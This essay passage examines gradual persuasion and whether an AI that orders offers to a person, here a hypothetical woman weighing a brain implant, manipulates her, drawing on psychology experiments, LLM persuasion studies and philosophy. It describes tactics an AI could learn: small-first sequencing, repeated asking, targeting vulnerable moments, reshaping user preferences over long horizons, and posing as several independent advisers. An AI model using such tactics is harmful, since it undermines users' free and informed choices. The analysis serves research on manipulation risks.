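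Participants also seem to have noticed some important changes even though the voltage rose in equal steps. In a 2008 reanalysis of Milgram's data, Dominic Packer found that participants who disobeyed were most likely to do so at 150 volts, when the learner first demanded to be let out. That shock was only 15 volts stronger than the one before, but continuing meant going against the learner's explicit protest. Similarly, Ana might accept a series of wearable devices but refuse the first one that requires surgery.

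### Gradual and abrupt dishonesty

One experiment was well designed to isolate gradation, but its results have not held up. Gino and Bazerman (*When misconduct goes unnoticed*, 2009) showed 76 people photographs of jars of pennies, each with an estimate of how much money the jar held. To approve an estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true value. They earned 4% of each estimate they approved, so inflated estimates earned them more, but approving a bad one carried a small risk of a $5 penalty.

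Every jar held about $10. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds before they jumped to about $14. The other group's estimates climbed by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. From the eleventh round on, both groups judged identical estimates. The gradual group approved 52% of them, and the abrupt group approved 24%.

In a second study, 74 people went through 12 such rounds and then made their own estimates of four more jars, earning money if they were accurate. Their estimates averaged $11.14 in the gradual group and $10.23 in the abrupt group. If this difference were reliable, it would mean that small steps had changed what people believed as well as what they were willing to sign.

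Some of the details are odd. The gradual group's approval rate in the first study rose from 26% in round 11 to 61% in round 12, although the estimates in those two rounds differed by a cent, as did the amounts in the jars. In the second study, the statistical test of the approval rates is based on 200 decisions, but 74 people judging two estimates each would make only 148.

Bazerman has since withdrawn his support for the paper. In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators record where their data came from, that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study and that it did not confirm the original. He also wrote that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he never had the raw data. Harvard Business School concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers, as *The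 Fraudulent Science of Success* reports. Gino has denied wrongdoing. Without a successful replication, the penny experiments don't provide evidence that gradual change makes people more accepting.

*The Slippery Slope* (2015), by David Welsh and colleagues, examines people's own cheating rather than their tolerance of other people's. In one experiment, according to the researchers' summary quoted in Big Think, participants solved problems for money in three rounds, and the reward for cheating grew each time. Half cheated in the first round, for 25 cents a problem, and 60% cheated in the last, for $2.50 a problem. In another group, which had no chance to cheat until the last round, only about 30% did.

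Welsh and colleagues attribute the difference to moral disengagement, which means finding excuses that make wrongdoing feel acceptable. But people in the gradual group had also had two earlier chances to cheat and see that nothing happened to them. They may have learned that cheating was safe, and they might have learned it just as well if the reward had been $2.50 from the start. A group that could cheat for $2.50 in every round would help separate the two explanations.

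Ana does nothing wrong by accepting a headband, so she has no guilt to excuse. She could still learn, as the cheaters may have, that a step she was nervous about had no bad consequences. That lesson applies to the next step only as far as the two steps are alike, and the fact that a drug did no harm is poor evidence that an operation will be safe.

### Steps too small to matter

A chain can end badly even if accepting one step doesn't make a person more likely to accept the next. The philosopher Warren Quinn described such a case in *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990). A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Each week he can stay where he is or move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never move back down.

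Every week the offer looks good, because he gets $10,000 for a change he can't feel. But the high settings are agony, and at 1,000 he would gladly return all the money to go back to 0. His preferences are circular even though they never change. He prefers each setting to the one before it, all the way up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000.

Something similar could happen to Ana after an implant. Suppose the AI offers 200 software updates, each saving her a few minutes a day by taking over another half a percent of her planning. She may find no update worth refusing. After the last one, the AI does all her planning. She would have immediately refused this as a single offer, and she still dislikes it as much as ever.

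Quinn answers that the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point before he starts, and stop there. He will still want to take one more step, but he expected and allowed for that desire when he made the plan, so it gives him no new reason to abandon it.

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy (1997), and later Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore (2006), reply that the puzzle describes an impossible case, because at least one step must make the man feel worse. He may be unable to tell setting 500 from setting 501 by comparing them directly. But if he can tell 480 from 501 and can't tell 480 from 500, he has found a difference between 500 and 501. Similarly, Ana might see no change from one update to the next but a clear change if she compared her present week with one from before the updates began.

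Arithmetic supports this reply. The thousand steps pay $10 million in total. If the man would give back more than that to be free of the pain, he values being free of it at more than $10 million, or more than $10,000 a step on average. Some steps must therefore be bad bargains, even if he can't identify them. Someone who sides with Quinn can answer that pain matters only because of how it feels, so a step he can't feel does him no harm, and the harm of the whole sequence isn't the sum of the harms of its steps. This is the main point in dispute, and the self-torturer's experience can't resolve it.

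Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman (2012) accept the case but think he can manage without an exact plan. His goal of living without much pain is vague, like the goal of eating healthily. No single biscuit ruins a diet, so a dieter can eat any particular one, but has to turn some down eventually. On this view, Ana could reasonably stop after 40 updates without being able to show that 40 is better than 41, but she couldn't reasonably accept every update on the ground that it makes no difference.

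Another objection is that a plan doesn't stop someone who would rather break it. If the man expects to take one more step whenever he reaches his stopping point, his real choice at the beginning is between 0 and 1,000, and he should refuse the first $10,000. Refusing keeps him safe, but he gives up money he could have earned with almost no pain. Ana would similarly give up better sleep if she turned down the headband because she did not trust herself to refuse the link.

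### Steps that change what a person wants

The self-torturer judges every step by the same values. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander describes a case in which the steps change the chooser's values. Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to commit murder. Gandhi would never take a pill that turned him into a murderer, but 1% seems safe, and he could do a lot of good with the money. After taking it, he is slightly less bothered by murder, so he has slightly less reason to refuse a second pill.

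As an invented example, suppose Gandhi starts with 100 points of reluctance and each pill removes one. Each pill does more harm than the one before, because losing the first point hardly affects how he behaves, while losing the last removes all restraint. The original Gandhi would put the harm of each pill at $80 million divided by the number of points left before he takes it. Later Gandhis care less about that harm, in proportion to the reluctance they have lost. Each pill pays $1 million.

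| Points left before the pill | Harm as the original Gandhi sees it | Harm as the Gandhi taking the pill sees it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |
| 90 | $0.89 million | $0.8 million |
| 80 | $1 million | $0.8 million |
| 50 | $1.6 million | $0.8 million |
| 10 | $8 million | $0.8 million |
| 1 | $80 million | $0.8 million |

The original Gandhi would want to stop at 80 points, because the first 20 pills bring in $20 million and do about $18 million worth of harm by his standards, while all 100 bring in $100 million and do about $415 million worth. But Gandhi judges each pill by the standards he has when he reaches it, sees a net gain of $200,000, and takes it.

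Planning ahead doesn't solve the problem, because later Gandhis make new plans. The Gandhi with 80 points cares 80% as much about the harm, so he would rather stop at 64. The Gandhi with 64 points would rather stop at 51, and the one with 51 at 41. Each intends to stop soon and none wants to reach zero.

Alexander recommends a fence, a stopping point that Gandhi chooses in advance and commits to defending. Suppose that before the first pill he gives a friend $2 million, which the friend will return only if he stops at 80 points. Going on to 64 would gain him about $1.8 million by the values he will have at 80, which is less than the deposit, so he would do better to stop. He has to arrange this early, because a Gandhi who had already fallen to 40 points would set the fence lower.

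The name comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied the choices people converge on without discussion because those choices stand out. A fence should stand out in the same way. If Gandhi picks 83 for no particular reason, he can easily argue later that 82 would do as well. Alexander also applies the idea to someone who stays up past bedtime playing a computer game, one more minute at a time. The player's values barely change from minute to minute, so a fence can help with chains like Quinn's too.

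A slope of this kind can stop partway if the harm of each further step rises faster than the person's concern falls. In the table, the harm of the next pill doubles each time Gandhi's reluctance halves, which exactly cancels his loss of concern. If the harm quadrupled instead, the original Gandhi would want to stop at 89 points, and later Gandhis would go past that but stop at 80 without any fence.

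Nobody knows either rate for Ana. The headband probably won't change what she cares about any more than a good night's sleep would. A stimulator that reduces anxiety could make the implant seem less frightening, either by removing an exaggerated fear or by dulling reasonable caution. Gandhi learns nothing about murder from the pills, so his original self has good reason to keep his later selves from going further. But Ana may learn things along the way that her earlier self should have wanted to know, and a fence would hold her back even then.

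If Ana still wants a limit, "nothing inside my skull" would work better than her original refusal to let a machine take part in her thinking. She and the AI could argue for months about whether a particular implant takes part in her thinking, but they would have little doubt about whether it requires opening her skull. She could ask her sister to hold her to the limit, and agree to change it only if she still wants to after waiting six months and talking it over with her sister.

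The two thought experiments also differ in what the person would say at the end of the chain. The self-torturer would complain, because he still hates pain, while a Gandhi with no reluctance left would say he was content. A survey of people who had finished an enhancement programme could therefore detect a problem like Quinn's but would miss one like Gandhi's. Whether approval after the change counts as consent is a separate question.

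### Twenty steps and a second request

A long chain gives people many chances to refuse. Suppose a programme has 20 steps, and someone who reaches any step has a 95% chance of accepting it. The chance of accepting all 20 is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

So about 64% of such people would refuse somewhere along the way. Now suppose the sequencer may ask once more after each refusal, and that the second answer doesn't depend on the first. Someone drops out at a given step only by refusing twice, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of the time. The chance of getting through all 20 steps becomes:

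0.9975²⁰ ≈ 0.95

The foot-in-the-door effect would make much less difference. Burger's review implies that a small first request multiplies the odds of agreement by about 1.8. If each acceptance multiplied the odds of accepting the next step by the same factor, and the effect didn't build up, the chance of accepting any step after the first would rise from 95% to about 97%, and the chance of accepting all 20 would be about 55%.

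Repeated asking is powerful because a person has to refuse every request but only has to agree once. When the step is surgery, that one yes may also be hard to undo. If each answer were independent and there were no limit on requests, even very reluctant people would eventually agree. Someone with a 5% chance of accepting the link each time, asked once a month for five years, would have about a 95% chance of accepting it at some point.

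But second answers usually do depend on the first. People who refuse because they are busy may well agree next week, but those who don't want brain surgery will still not want it. The chain's success therefore depends on how many refusals are temporary.

| Share of refusers who accept when asked again | Chance of accepting all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 36% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 95% (independent answers) | 95% |

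On these assumptions, asking again has a larger effect than the foot-in-the-door technique if more than about 41% of refusers change their answer. The true share could be low if the second request annoys people and they refuse more firmly, or high if the sequencer waits until they are tired or in a good mood.

People who accept one step may also be more likely to accept the others. Suppose 95% of people would accept anything the programme offered and 5% would accept nothing. A survey that asked everyone about each step separately would still find 95% willing to accept each one, but 95% of people would complete all 20 steps after being asked only once at each. Asking again wouldn't increase the number who finished. A company that knew only the survey's 20 separate rates couldn't tell whether the same people were refusing each time. To find out, it would have to follow the same people from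 step to step and record every request.

Ana has carefully considered her refusal of the link, so her chance of accepting on any given day may be far below 5%. Even if it were one in a thousand, 60 monthly requests would have about a 6% chance of getting at least one yes. This assumes her chance stays the same for five years, but it could rise if the stimulator or the implant changed how she felt about the link.

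## When the one who orders the offers is a machine

In nearly every experiment, a person made the requests. The charity website was an exception, and the petition still raised compliance. Few people feel awkward refusing a web page, so the tactic can't depend entirely on the discomfort of refusing someone face to face. It is harder to predict how people will respond to a machine that holds a conversation, because they may treat it partly as a person and partly as a tool.

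The AI in Ana's case also chooses the order of the offers itself, whereas researchers fixed the order of the website's pages in advance.

### Robots, chatbots and avatars

Seungcheol Lee and Yuhua Liang tested foot-in-the-door with a robot in 2019. They found a strong effect that did not depend on how credible the robot was. If the small request worked mainly by building on trust in the requester's expertise, it should have worked better for a more credible robot. People could still learn something simpler from a first request, such as that the robot asks for harmless things.

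A German experiment with a bank's chatbot measured the effect in more detail. Participants asked the chatbot whether their debit card would work in the United States. After answering, the chatbot asked some of them to rate the conversation from one to five stars. It then asked all participants whether they would spend five to seven minutes on a questionnaire. For some participants the chatbot was also more human-like. It called itself Alex, made small talk and responded when they said how they were.

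| Chatbot | Questionnaire request only | Star rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 77% |
| Human-like | 84% | 95% |

The star rating raised the share of people who agreed by 14 percentage points with the plain chatbot and 11 with the human-like one. Giving the chatbot a name and small talk raised it more than this tactic did. The researchers wrote that the rating made people more than twice as likely to agree, but their figure of 2.5 is an odds ratio. With the plain chatbot, the share who agreed was about 1.2 times as large with the rating as without it.

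Even these gains may be too high. The results cover 153 of the 308 people who started the experiment. Most of the others dropped out or failed a check on whether they had noticed what the chatbot did. But the researchers also removed 22 people for declining to give a star rating, which is the same mistake as leaving out the passers-by who won't sign the landmine petition.

By a rough calculation, counting the 22 people who refused to give a rating could reverse the result. The calculation assumes that the chatbot requested a rating from half of the 179 people who passed the checks. About 86% of those who gave a rating agreed to the questionnaire, compared with about 74% of those who were asked only for the questionnaire. If none of the refusers would have agreed, the 86% falls to about 65%, and the tactic lowers compliance. The two groups are equal if about 35% of the refusers would have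 agreed. The published result therefore can't show that asking for a rating got the bank more questionnaires.

Experiments also conflict on whether the requester has to seem human. In the chatbot experiment, the researchers found no sign that the tactic worked better when people felt more human contact, although 153 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. *To Be or Not to Be Human-Like in Virtual World* describes a test in Second Life, an online world in which players appear as characters called avatars. An avatar made only the target request to 200 players, and made a preparatory request before the target request to another 200. The tactic worked overall, but its success depended on the avatar looking like a man or woman rather than a flower, balloon or cube. The researchers suggest that a cube gives people too little sense of another person's presence to set off the processes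 that usually make the tactic work.

These two experiments varied different things, which may explain the conflict. Players in Second Life know that people usually control the avatars, so they may assume that a person controls even a talking cube. No person operated the bank's chatbot, but even its plain version answered questions in ordinary language. *(Un-)persuasive robots* (Boos, Schauer and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments on how human-like cues in robots affect foot-in-the-door.

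Results from human requesters don't always carry over to machines. When researchers had a robot use door-in-the-face, people accepted the extreme request surprisingly often, and accepted the smaller one less often than people did in Cialdini's original experiment. A robot's concession may not create the same feeling of obligation as a person's. People may also have been curious to see what would happen if they said yes to a robot.

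In all these experiments, the researchers wrote the requests and chose their order. They tested whether people respond to a fixed sequence from a machine, which is a much narrower question than whether a machine could find a better sequence for each person.

### Conversations with language models

Language models can adapt to each reply, and researchers have recently mostly studied how much a single conversation with one changes people's minds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such test covered here. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, ran nine studies of the company's Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

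Participants first rated their view on a question of public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it with the model for at least five turns each. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal of arguing for one side. In one version, they also told it to use particular manipulative techniques. In another, they left out the techniques and told it not to deceive anyone or make things up. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

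The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, and it used manipulative techniques when told to. But it did not consistently succeed more when it used them more often, and the results differed between subjects and countries. Counting the manipulative remarks in a model's transcripts is therefore not enough to measure its influence. Counting would work even worse for Ana's five offers, because a reviewer could read each conversation and find nothing wrong. The reviewer would have to compare what she accepted with what she would have accepted if the offers had come in a different order.

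After the conversation, the researchers asked participants to commit to something in principle, and then to commit money. This sequence resembles foot-in-the-door, with a small request followed by a larger one, but the study can't show whether the first commitment raised the second because every group received both requests. To test that, the researchers would have needed a group that they asked only for money.

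Other recent experiments also tested persuasion within a conversation. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Hackenburg and others found in 2025 that models persuaded people mainly by supplying many facts, and that tailoring the argument to the individual had only a small effect. Lin and colleagues likewise found that models changed voters' minds in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. But Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. Models have outperformed human persuaders who had a financial incentive to succeed.

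These studies make it plausible that an AI could talk some people into accepting an implant, but they don't show that it would do better by offering a headband first. If facts are mainly what persuades people, the AI might do just as well by giving Ana all the evidence about the implant on the first day. A sequence of offers could still help by supplying facts that a conversation can't, such as how the headband affects her own sleep.

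Research on what a system remembers comes a little closer to the question. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) describes an experiment in which 113 people made three decisions about fitness, nutrition and investment with advice from a chatbot based on GPT-4. When the chatbot had information about the participants, including transcripts of their earlier conversations, they moved more of their resources to the options it recommended. But the researchers supplied the transcripts together with each person's demographic details, tendency to conform and interest in the task, so any of these could have caused the difference. The chatbot also did not control the order of the decisions.

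Vonschallen and colleagues list foot-in-the-door among the techniques a conversational agent might use, and note that an agent with information about its user could refer to her previous commitments. To test this, an experiment would need to give every chatbot memory of the user but let only some of them mention her earlier commitments.

### A two-step example

An AI could learn to make small offers before larger ones without anyone telling it to. The usual model of such a system is a Markov decision process. At each step, the system observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state. Training searches for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

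Standard versions treat a person's preferences as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let them change. They add a "cognitive state", written θ, which covers anything that affects how a person judges what the system does, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The process then depends on the probability

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

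that action a will turn the present situation s and cognitive state θ into a new situation s′ and a new cognitive state θ′. In their model, the person's own judgement at some point in time supplies the reward. The example here uses a cruder reward, which is whether she accepts.

Suppose an AI meets a customer twice and can offer her either the headband or the link each time. Unlike Ana, this customer has no settled view of the link. The company gives the AI one point if she accepts the link and nothing if she accepts the headband. She has an 80% chance of accepting the headband. Her chance of accepting the link depends on her attitude.

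| Attitude | When she has it | Chance of accepting the link |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided | At the first meeting | 20% |
| Warm | After accepting the headband | 40% |
| Cold | After refusing either offer | 10% |

It is easiest to start from the second meeting. If she hasn't accepted the link by then, the AI should offer it whatever her attitude, because nothing else can earn a point. The only real choice is what to offer at the first meeting. The chance that she ends up with the link is:

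link first: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28

headband first: 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34

The best policy is to offer the headband first, although the AI earns nothing for it. If there were only one meeting, it would be best to offer the link.

The percentages are invented, and the result depends on them. If accepting the headband raised her chance of accepting the link to less than 32.5%, the AI would do better to start with the link. The result also depends on how much harm a refusal does. If refusing left her undecided, with a 20% chance of accepting the link at the next meeting, both orders would give 36%. So a small first offer helps the AI only if the gain in willingness outweighs the loss of one chance to make the large offer.

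Training on acceptances would give the AI no reason to prefer teaching her something over making her uncomfortable about refusing, because the calculation is the same whatever makes her more likely to accept.

### Learning the order without instructions

The AI could learn to start small without a programmer working out these probabilities or writing that rule. It could try different orders on many customers, and training would shift it towards the orders that led to more acceptances. This works only if training varies the order and gives the headband some credit for what happens at the next meeting.

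A small-to-large order can also appear without planning. Suppose the company gives the AI a point whenever a customer accepts any product, and the AI considers only the customer's next answer. It will offer the headband first because the chance of acceptance is 80%, compared with 20% for the link. Once the customer has a headband, only the link is left to offer.

Researchers could distinguish the two systems by retraining each on simulated customers whose answer about the link doesn't depend on what they accepted before. The system that gets a point only for the link should stop offering the headband, because offering it at the first meeting now wastes a chance. The system that looks for the easiest next sale should still offer the headband first. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests similar evidence of planning. If a system changes its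 behaviour in whatever way maintains its influence on a person, it seems to be using that influence to reach an objective. This evidence doesn't settle whether manipulation requires such planning.

Language models can also learn these tactics from the human-written text they are trained on. Carroll and colleagues note that this text contains manipulation, and a model trained to imitate it can reproduce the tactics without being rewarded for them. In *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025), a Pepper robot running a language model consistently paid compliments and stayed positive, whether or not people followed its advice. Its behaviour matched several of Cialdini's principles of influence. A model trained on sales manuals might suggest a small first step because it is imitating them, just as it imitates letters when it writes a polite opening.

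Rewards based on people's reactions can then strengthen such habits. The 2023 paper gives the example of a video service that gets the most viewing time by leading people into a long series, which they finish because they have already spent hours on it. This can happen even if nobody at the company knows about sunk costs. But the incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour, because the system may have too little data to learn the tactic, or may settle on a policy that works fairly well and never find a better one.

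### How far ahead the system looks

In the two-step example, the AI started small only because it counted the second meeting. Carroll and colleagues show how a longer horizon can make even unwelcome influence worthwhile. They imagine a man called Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If an AI shows them to him, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. His first reaction scores −100, and each later one scores +100. The total is −100 after one step, zero after two and +100 after three. An AI that plans three or more steps ahead and adds up Bob's reactions as they occur therefore scores highest by changing him.

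They prove a general version for cases with two attitudes and a change that is predictable and permanent. If the AI can earn a higher average reward per step after changing the person than by leaving her as she is, then every optimal policy changes her when the horizon is long enough. The AI loses reward once, while making the change, but gains extra reward at every step afterward. If the change loses 100 points and then brings in one extra point per step, the AI recovers the loss after 100 steps. A programme of 200 software updates, like the one Ana might face after an implant, would be long enough.

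Making the system short-sighted doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more clicks today but makes users trust the recommendations less. A system that considers only the next click will use it, while one that looks further ahead will avoid it. An AI with many products to offer has a similar reason to be truthful. If it exaggerated the benefits of the headband, Ana would find out within a few weeks and be less likely to accept the drug. Honest descriptions may therefore be part of the policy that gets the most acceptances, in which case the accuracy of each offer is poor evidence about what the AI's training rewarded.

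Another approach is to change the reward. An AI could try to satisfy the preferences Ana had on the first day. This would count the link against the AI, but would also ignore anything she later had good reason to change her mind about. It could instead use her judgement at the end, but a system trained this way would be rewarded for changing Ana so that she approves of whatever it has done.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system may do almost nothing. One of their own proposals permits a policy only if the person would rate it at least as good as doing nothing under every attitude they have or could come to have. A policy that led Ana to the link would fail because she rejects the link now. A policy that stopped at the headband might pass, unless she could come to prefer no headband. An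 AI that could produce more varied attitudes in her would be allowed to offer her less.

### What superhuman prediction would add

A superhuman AI could decide which people should receive a small offer first, whereas a human charity worker has to treat most passers-by alike. How much this helps the AI depends on how differently people react. Guadagno and colleagues found that a small first request had opposite effects on students who did and didn't value consistency. Suppose, similarly, that a small first offer raises acceptance by 20 percentage points in half of all people and lowers it by 20 in the rest. Making that offer to everyone would have no average effect, but making it only to the half who respond well would raise acceptance across the whole population by ten points.

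But suppose the tactic raises compliance by 30 points in half of people and lowers it by 4 in the other half, which gives the 13-point average in Burger's review. A machine that used the tactic only on the first half would then raise the average gain from 13 to just 15 points. A machine could exceed the averages from human experiments, but a better model of each person helps much only if the tactic lowers compliance in many of them.

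Patience can be added to the two-step example directly. A salesman with a monthly target may value a sale next month less than a sale today. If γ is the value of a later sale as a share of a present one, the two orders are worth:

link first: 0.2 + 0.08γ

headband first: 0.34γ

Starting with the headband is better only when γ is above about 0.77. A salesman who values next month's sale at 70% of today's should start with the link, while an AI that values next month's sale as much as today's should start with the headband. Waiting also avoids the drop in agreement that Chartrand and colleagues found when the same person made the second request immediately, though nobody has shown that the effect of agreeing to a small request lasts for months.

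When the AI makes an offer could matter more than the order of the offers. Suppose a person has a 10% chance of accepting the link on one day in ten, perhaps when she has slept badly and fallen behind at work, and no chance on the other days. She would have a 1% chance of accepting if the AI asked on a random day, but a 10% chance if it could recognise the right day, even without a smaller offer first. An experiment that gave everyone the offers on a fixed schedule would miss this effect.

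One AI could also run many agents that appear to be separate requesters. A stranger can make a second request at once without the drop in agreement, so one agent could offer the headband and another the drug on the same afternoon. Several agents could also seem to give independent advice. Suppose each of three advisers is right 70% of the time about whether a product suits someone, and that before hearing from them she thinks it equally likely to suit her or not. If all three independently recommend it, the probability that it suits her is:

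0.7³ ÷ (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 0.93

If the three agents are copies of one system that always give the same answer, their agreement adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 0.7. A person who doesn't know this would be far too confident, even if each agent described the product accurately. The AI would have misled her about who was advising her. Ana doesn't face this problem, because one AI openly makes all five offers.

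Evidence on the influence of several machines at once is mixed. In one experiment, four robots gave the same wrong answer before each participant replied, and people made no more mistakes than usual. In another, people made more mistakes when six robots gave the wrong answer in unison. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reports a conformity effect in a persuasive dialogue, in which people are more likely to change their position after the AI changes its own.

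### Limits on learning and the missing test

The AI may also have trouble learning which sequences work. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 28% and 34% in the two-step example, it would have to try each order on about 930 people. A large company could easily do this for two offers a week apart. But Ana's five offers take several years, so each trial would too, and the products would change in the meantime.

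Simulated customers would give faster results, but the AI would then learn what works on the simulation. Akbulut and colleagues similarly point out that safety tests are only as good as their simulated users. Records of earlier customers could help, but many of those who reached the link would have been open to it from the start, so the AI would learn little from the records about someone who had ruled it out.

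An AI can also be better than any human at prediction without being good at it. If Ana's answer depends on a conversation she has with her sister the night before, nobody can predict it months ahead. An AI might predict answers like hers correctly 60% of the time when the best human managed 55%. It would be superhuman in the sense used here, but the order it chose for its offers might hardly matter.

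None of the experiments described here let an AI choose the order of several real offers and compared the results with those from another order. The evidence consists of fixed sequences from simple machines, persuasive conversations with capable ones, and mathematical models of what a system could learn. A direct test would use the same AI, products and honest descriptions in three groups. The AI would choose the order for the first group, the order would be random for the second, and participants in the third would choose their own.

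If people in the AI's group accepted the final product no more often than the other participants, the AI's skill at prediction would not have made its ordering of the offers more effective. Researchers could test this without brain implants by using a digital assistant whose features take over more and more of a person's planning. They could recruit people who had said beforehand that they didn't want the last feature.

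## Whether an honest sequence is manipulation

Evidence that the AI's order of offers led more people to accept the link would not show that it manipulated anyone, because that depends on what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong. An order of offers could be manipulative but fairly harmless, or wrong for a reason unrelated to manipulation.

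Ana's AI tells no lies, so the simplest reason for calling it manipulative doesn't apply. But philosophers have proposed several other criteria for manipulation, and whether the five offers qualify depends on which one is used.

### What the main accounts look for

According to an old idea, manipulation bypasses a person's reason. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) takes an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which a dean hires psychologists to brainwash a lecturer called Beth into working harder. Beth's own reasoning plays no part in the change. But few everyday cases are like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that none of Irving's ten tactics would count as manipulation on this view, because Tonya still thinks about what to do while he nags her or makes her feel guilty.

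Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation would instead be too broad, since it would include a film of a car crash that discourages people from texting while driving. More careful versions count an influence as manipulation only if it makes someone respond less well to her reasons. Massimo Renzo's version includes getting someone to do the right thing for the wrong reason. If he is right, the AI could manipulate Ana into getting an implant that was good for her.

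Other philosophers define manipulation by its secrecy. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, so that they aren't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. This definition fits a surgeon who chooses the survival figure for its effect, but not a guilt trip. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows a case in which a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. He does this openly, and she cancels the trip anyway. Klenk also objects that requiring secrecy makes manipulation depend on the victim. On that view, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride hasn't manipulated him if the buyer notices, which suggests that buyers who don't notice are partly at fault.

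A third approach treats manipulation as trickery. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks she has reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to move someone's levers away from the settings he himself thinks are ideal for her. Iago can therefore manipulate Othello by drawing his attention to true but irrelevant information.

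Noggle defines the ideal by the influencer's own beliefs because lying works the same way. Someone who sincerely says the earth is flat is wrong but isn't lying. On this definition, an AI would not be manipulating Ana if it sincerely thought her fear of implants was excessive and used a series of gentle steps to reduce it. Gorin objects that this leaves out paternalistic manipulation, in which the manipulator uses underhand means to get someone to do what the manipulator sincerely believes is best for them.

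The view that manipulation is trickery also fits badly with nagging and sulking, which work by making refusal unpleasant. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who isn't convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. He could refuse, but it would be awkward. On the pressure account, such influence is manipulative even though it falls short of coercion. Most philosophers who hold this account say only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

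*Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) argues that manipulative pressure works only when the person acts against her own judgement of what is best, as people do when they give in to temptation. Pressure and trickery would then both be attempts to get someone to make a mistake. But the patient might sensibly think that taking a harmless drug is better than falling out with his doctor. He would have made no mistake, yet the doctor would still seem to have manipulated him.

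The last account concerns how the manipulator chooses a method. Gorin argues that someone who cares only about what works will use good reasons whenever they work better than bad ones. In a case he calls "Trust Me", a man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. Until then, he gives you sensible advice and sound arguments to win your trust. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks the man was manipulating you all along, although everything he told you was true and you had good reason to trust him.

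Klenk turns this idea into a definition. Someone acts manipulatively if he aims to get a person to do, think or feel something by a method he uses without regard to whether it reveals any reasons she has for it. Klenk first called this disregard "carelessness". He now calls it "indifference" because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, the earlier word suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan with great care.

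### Ana's offers under each account

The verdict on Ana's AI depends on both the account of manipulation and the process that makes the order work. Suppose that after accepting the headband, the drug and the stimulator, Ana is more likely to accept the implant, and that only one process is responsible:

- **Self-perception:** she looks back at what she has accepted and decides that she is someone who welcomes enhancement.
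- **Pressure to be consistent:** she would find it awkward to refuse after saying yes three times.
- **Sunk costs:** she doesn't want to waste the months she spent training the stimulator.
- **Learning:** the earlier products were safe and useful, and the AI described them accurately.

In each case, the AI chose the order because it makes acceptance more likely, and has not told her this. In the table, that silence counts as relevant only in the last row.

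| What makes influence manipulative | Self-perception | Pressure to be consistent | Sunk costs | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It bypasses her reason altogether | No | No | No | No |
| It tricks her into a faulty state of mind | Yes, if she misreads herself | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| It puts pressure on her | No | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| The AI is indifferent to whether it reveals reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
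| It works by a process she can't easily notice | Usually | Usually not | Usually not | No |
| The plan behind it is hidden | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Secrecy needs two rows because an influence can be hidden in more than one way. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks whether it is the intended outcome, the psychological process or the way the influence was produced that has to be hidden. Ana can easily notice that she feels awkward about refusing, but she may not know that the AI expected this when it put the headband first.

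In the self-perception column, the accounts disagree about whether anything has gone wrong and, if so, what. If the AI picked offers that it knew she would accept, her acceptances are poor evidence that she is an enthusiast. If it also foresaw that she would conclude she was one, and relied on that mistake, it tricked her in Noggle's sense. But if accepting the products gave her a liking for enhancement that she didn't have before, her belief is now true, and it is harder to say which of her beliefs, desires or emotions is at fault. On the pressure account, neither version is manipulative, because she feels completely free to refuse.

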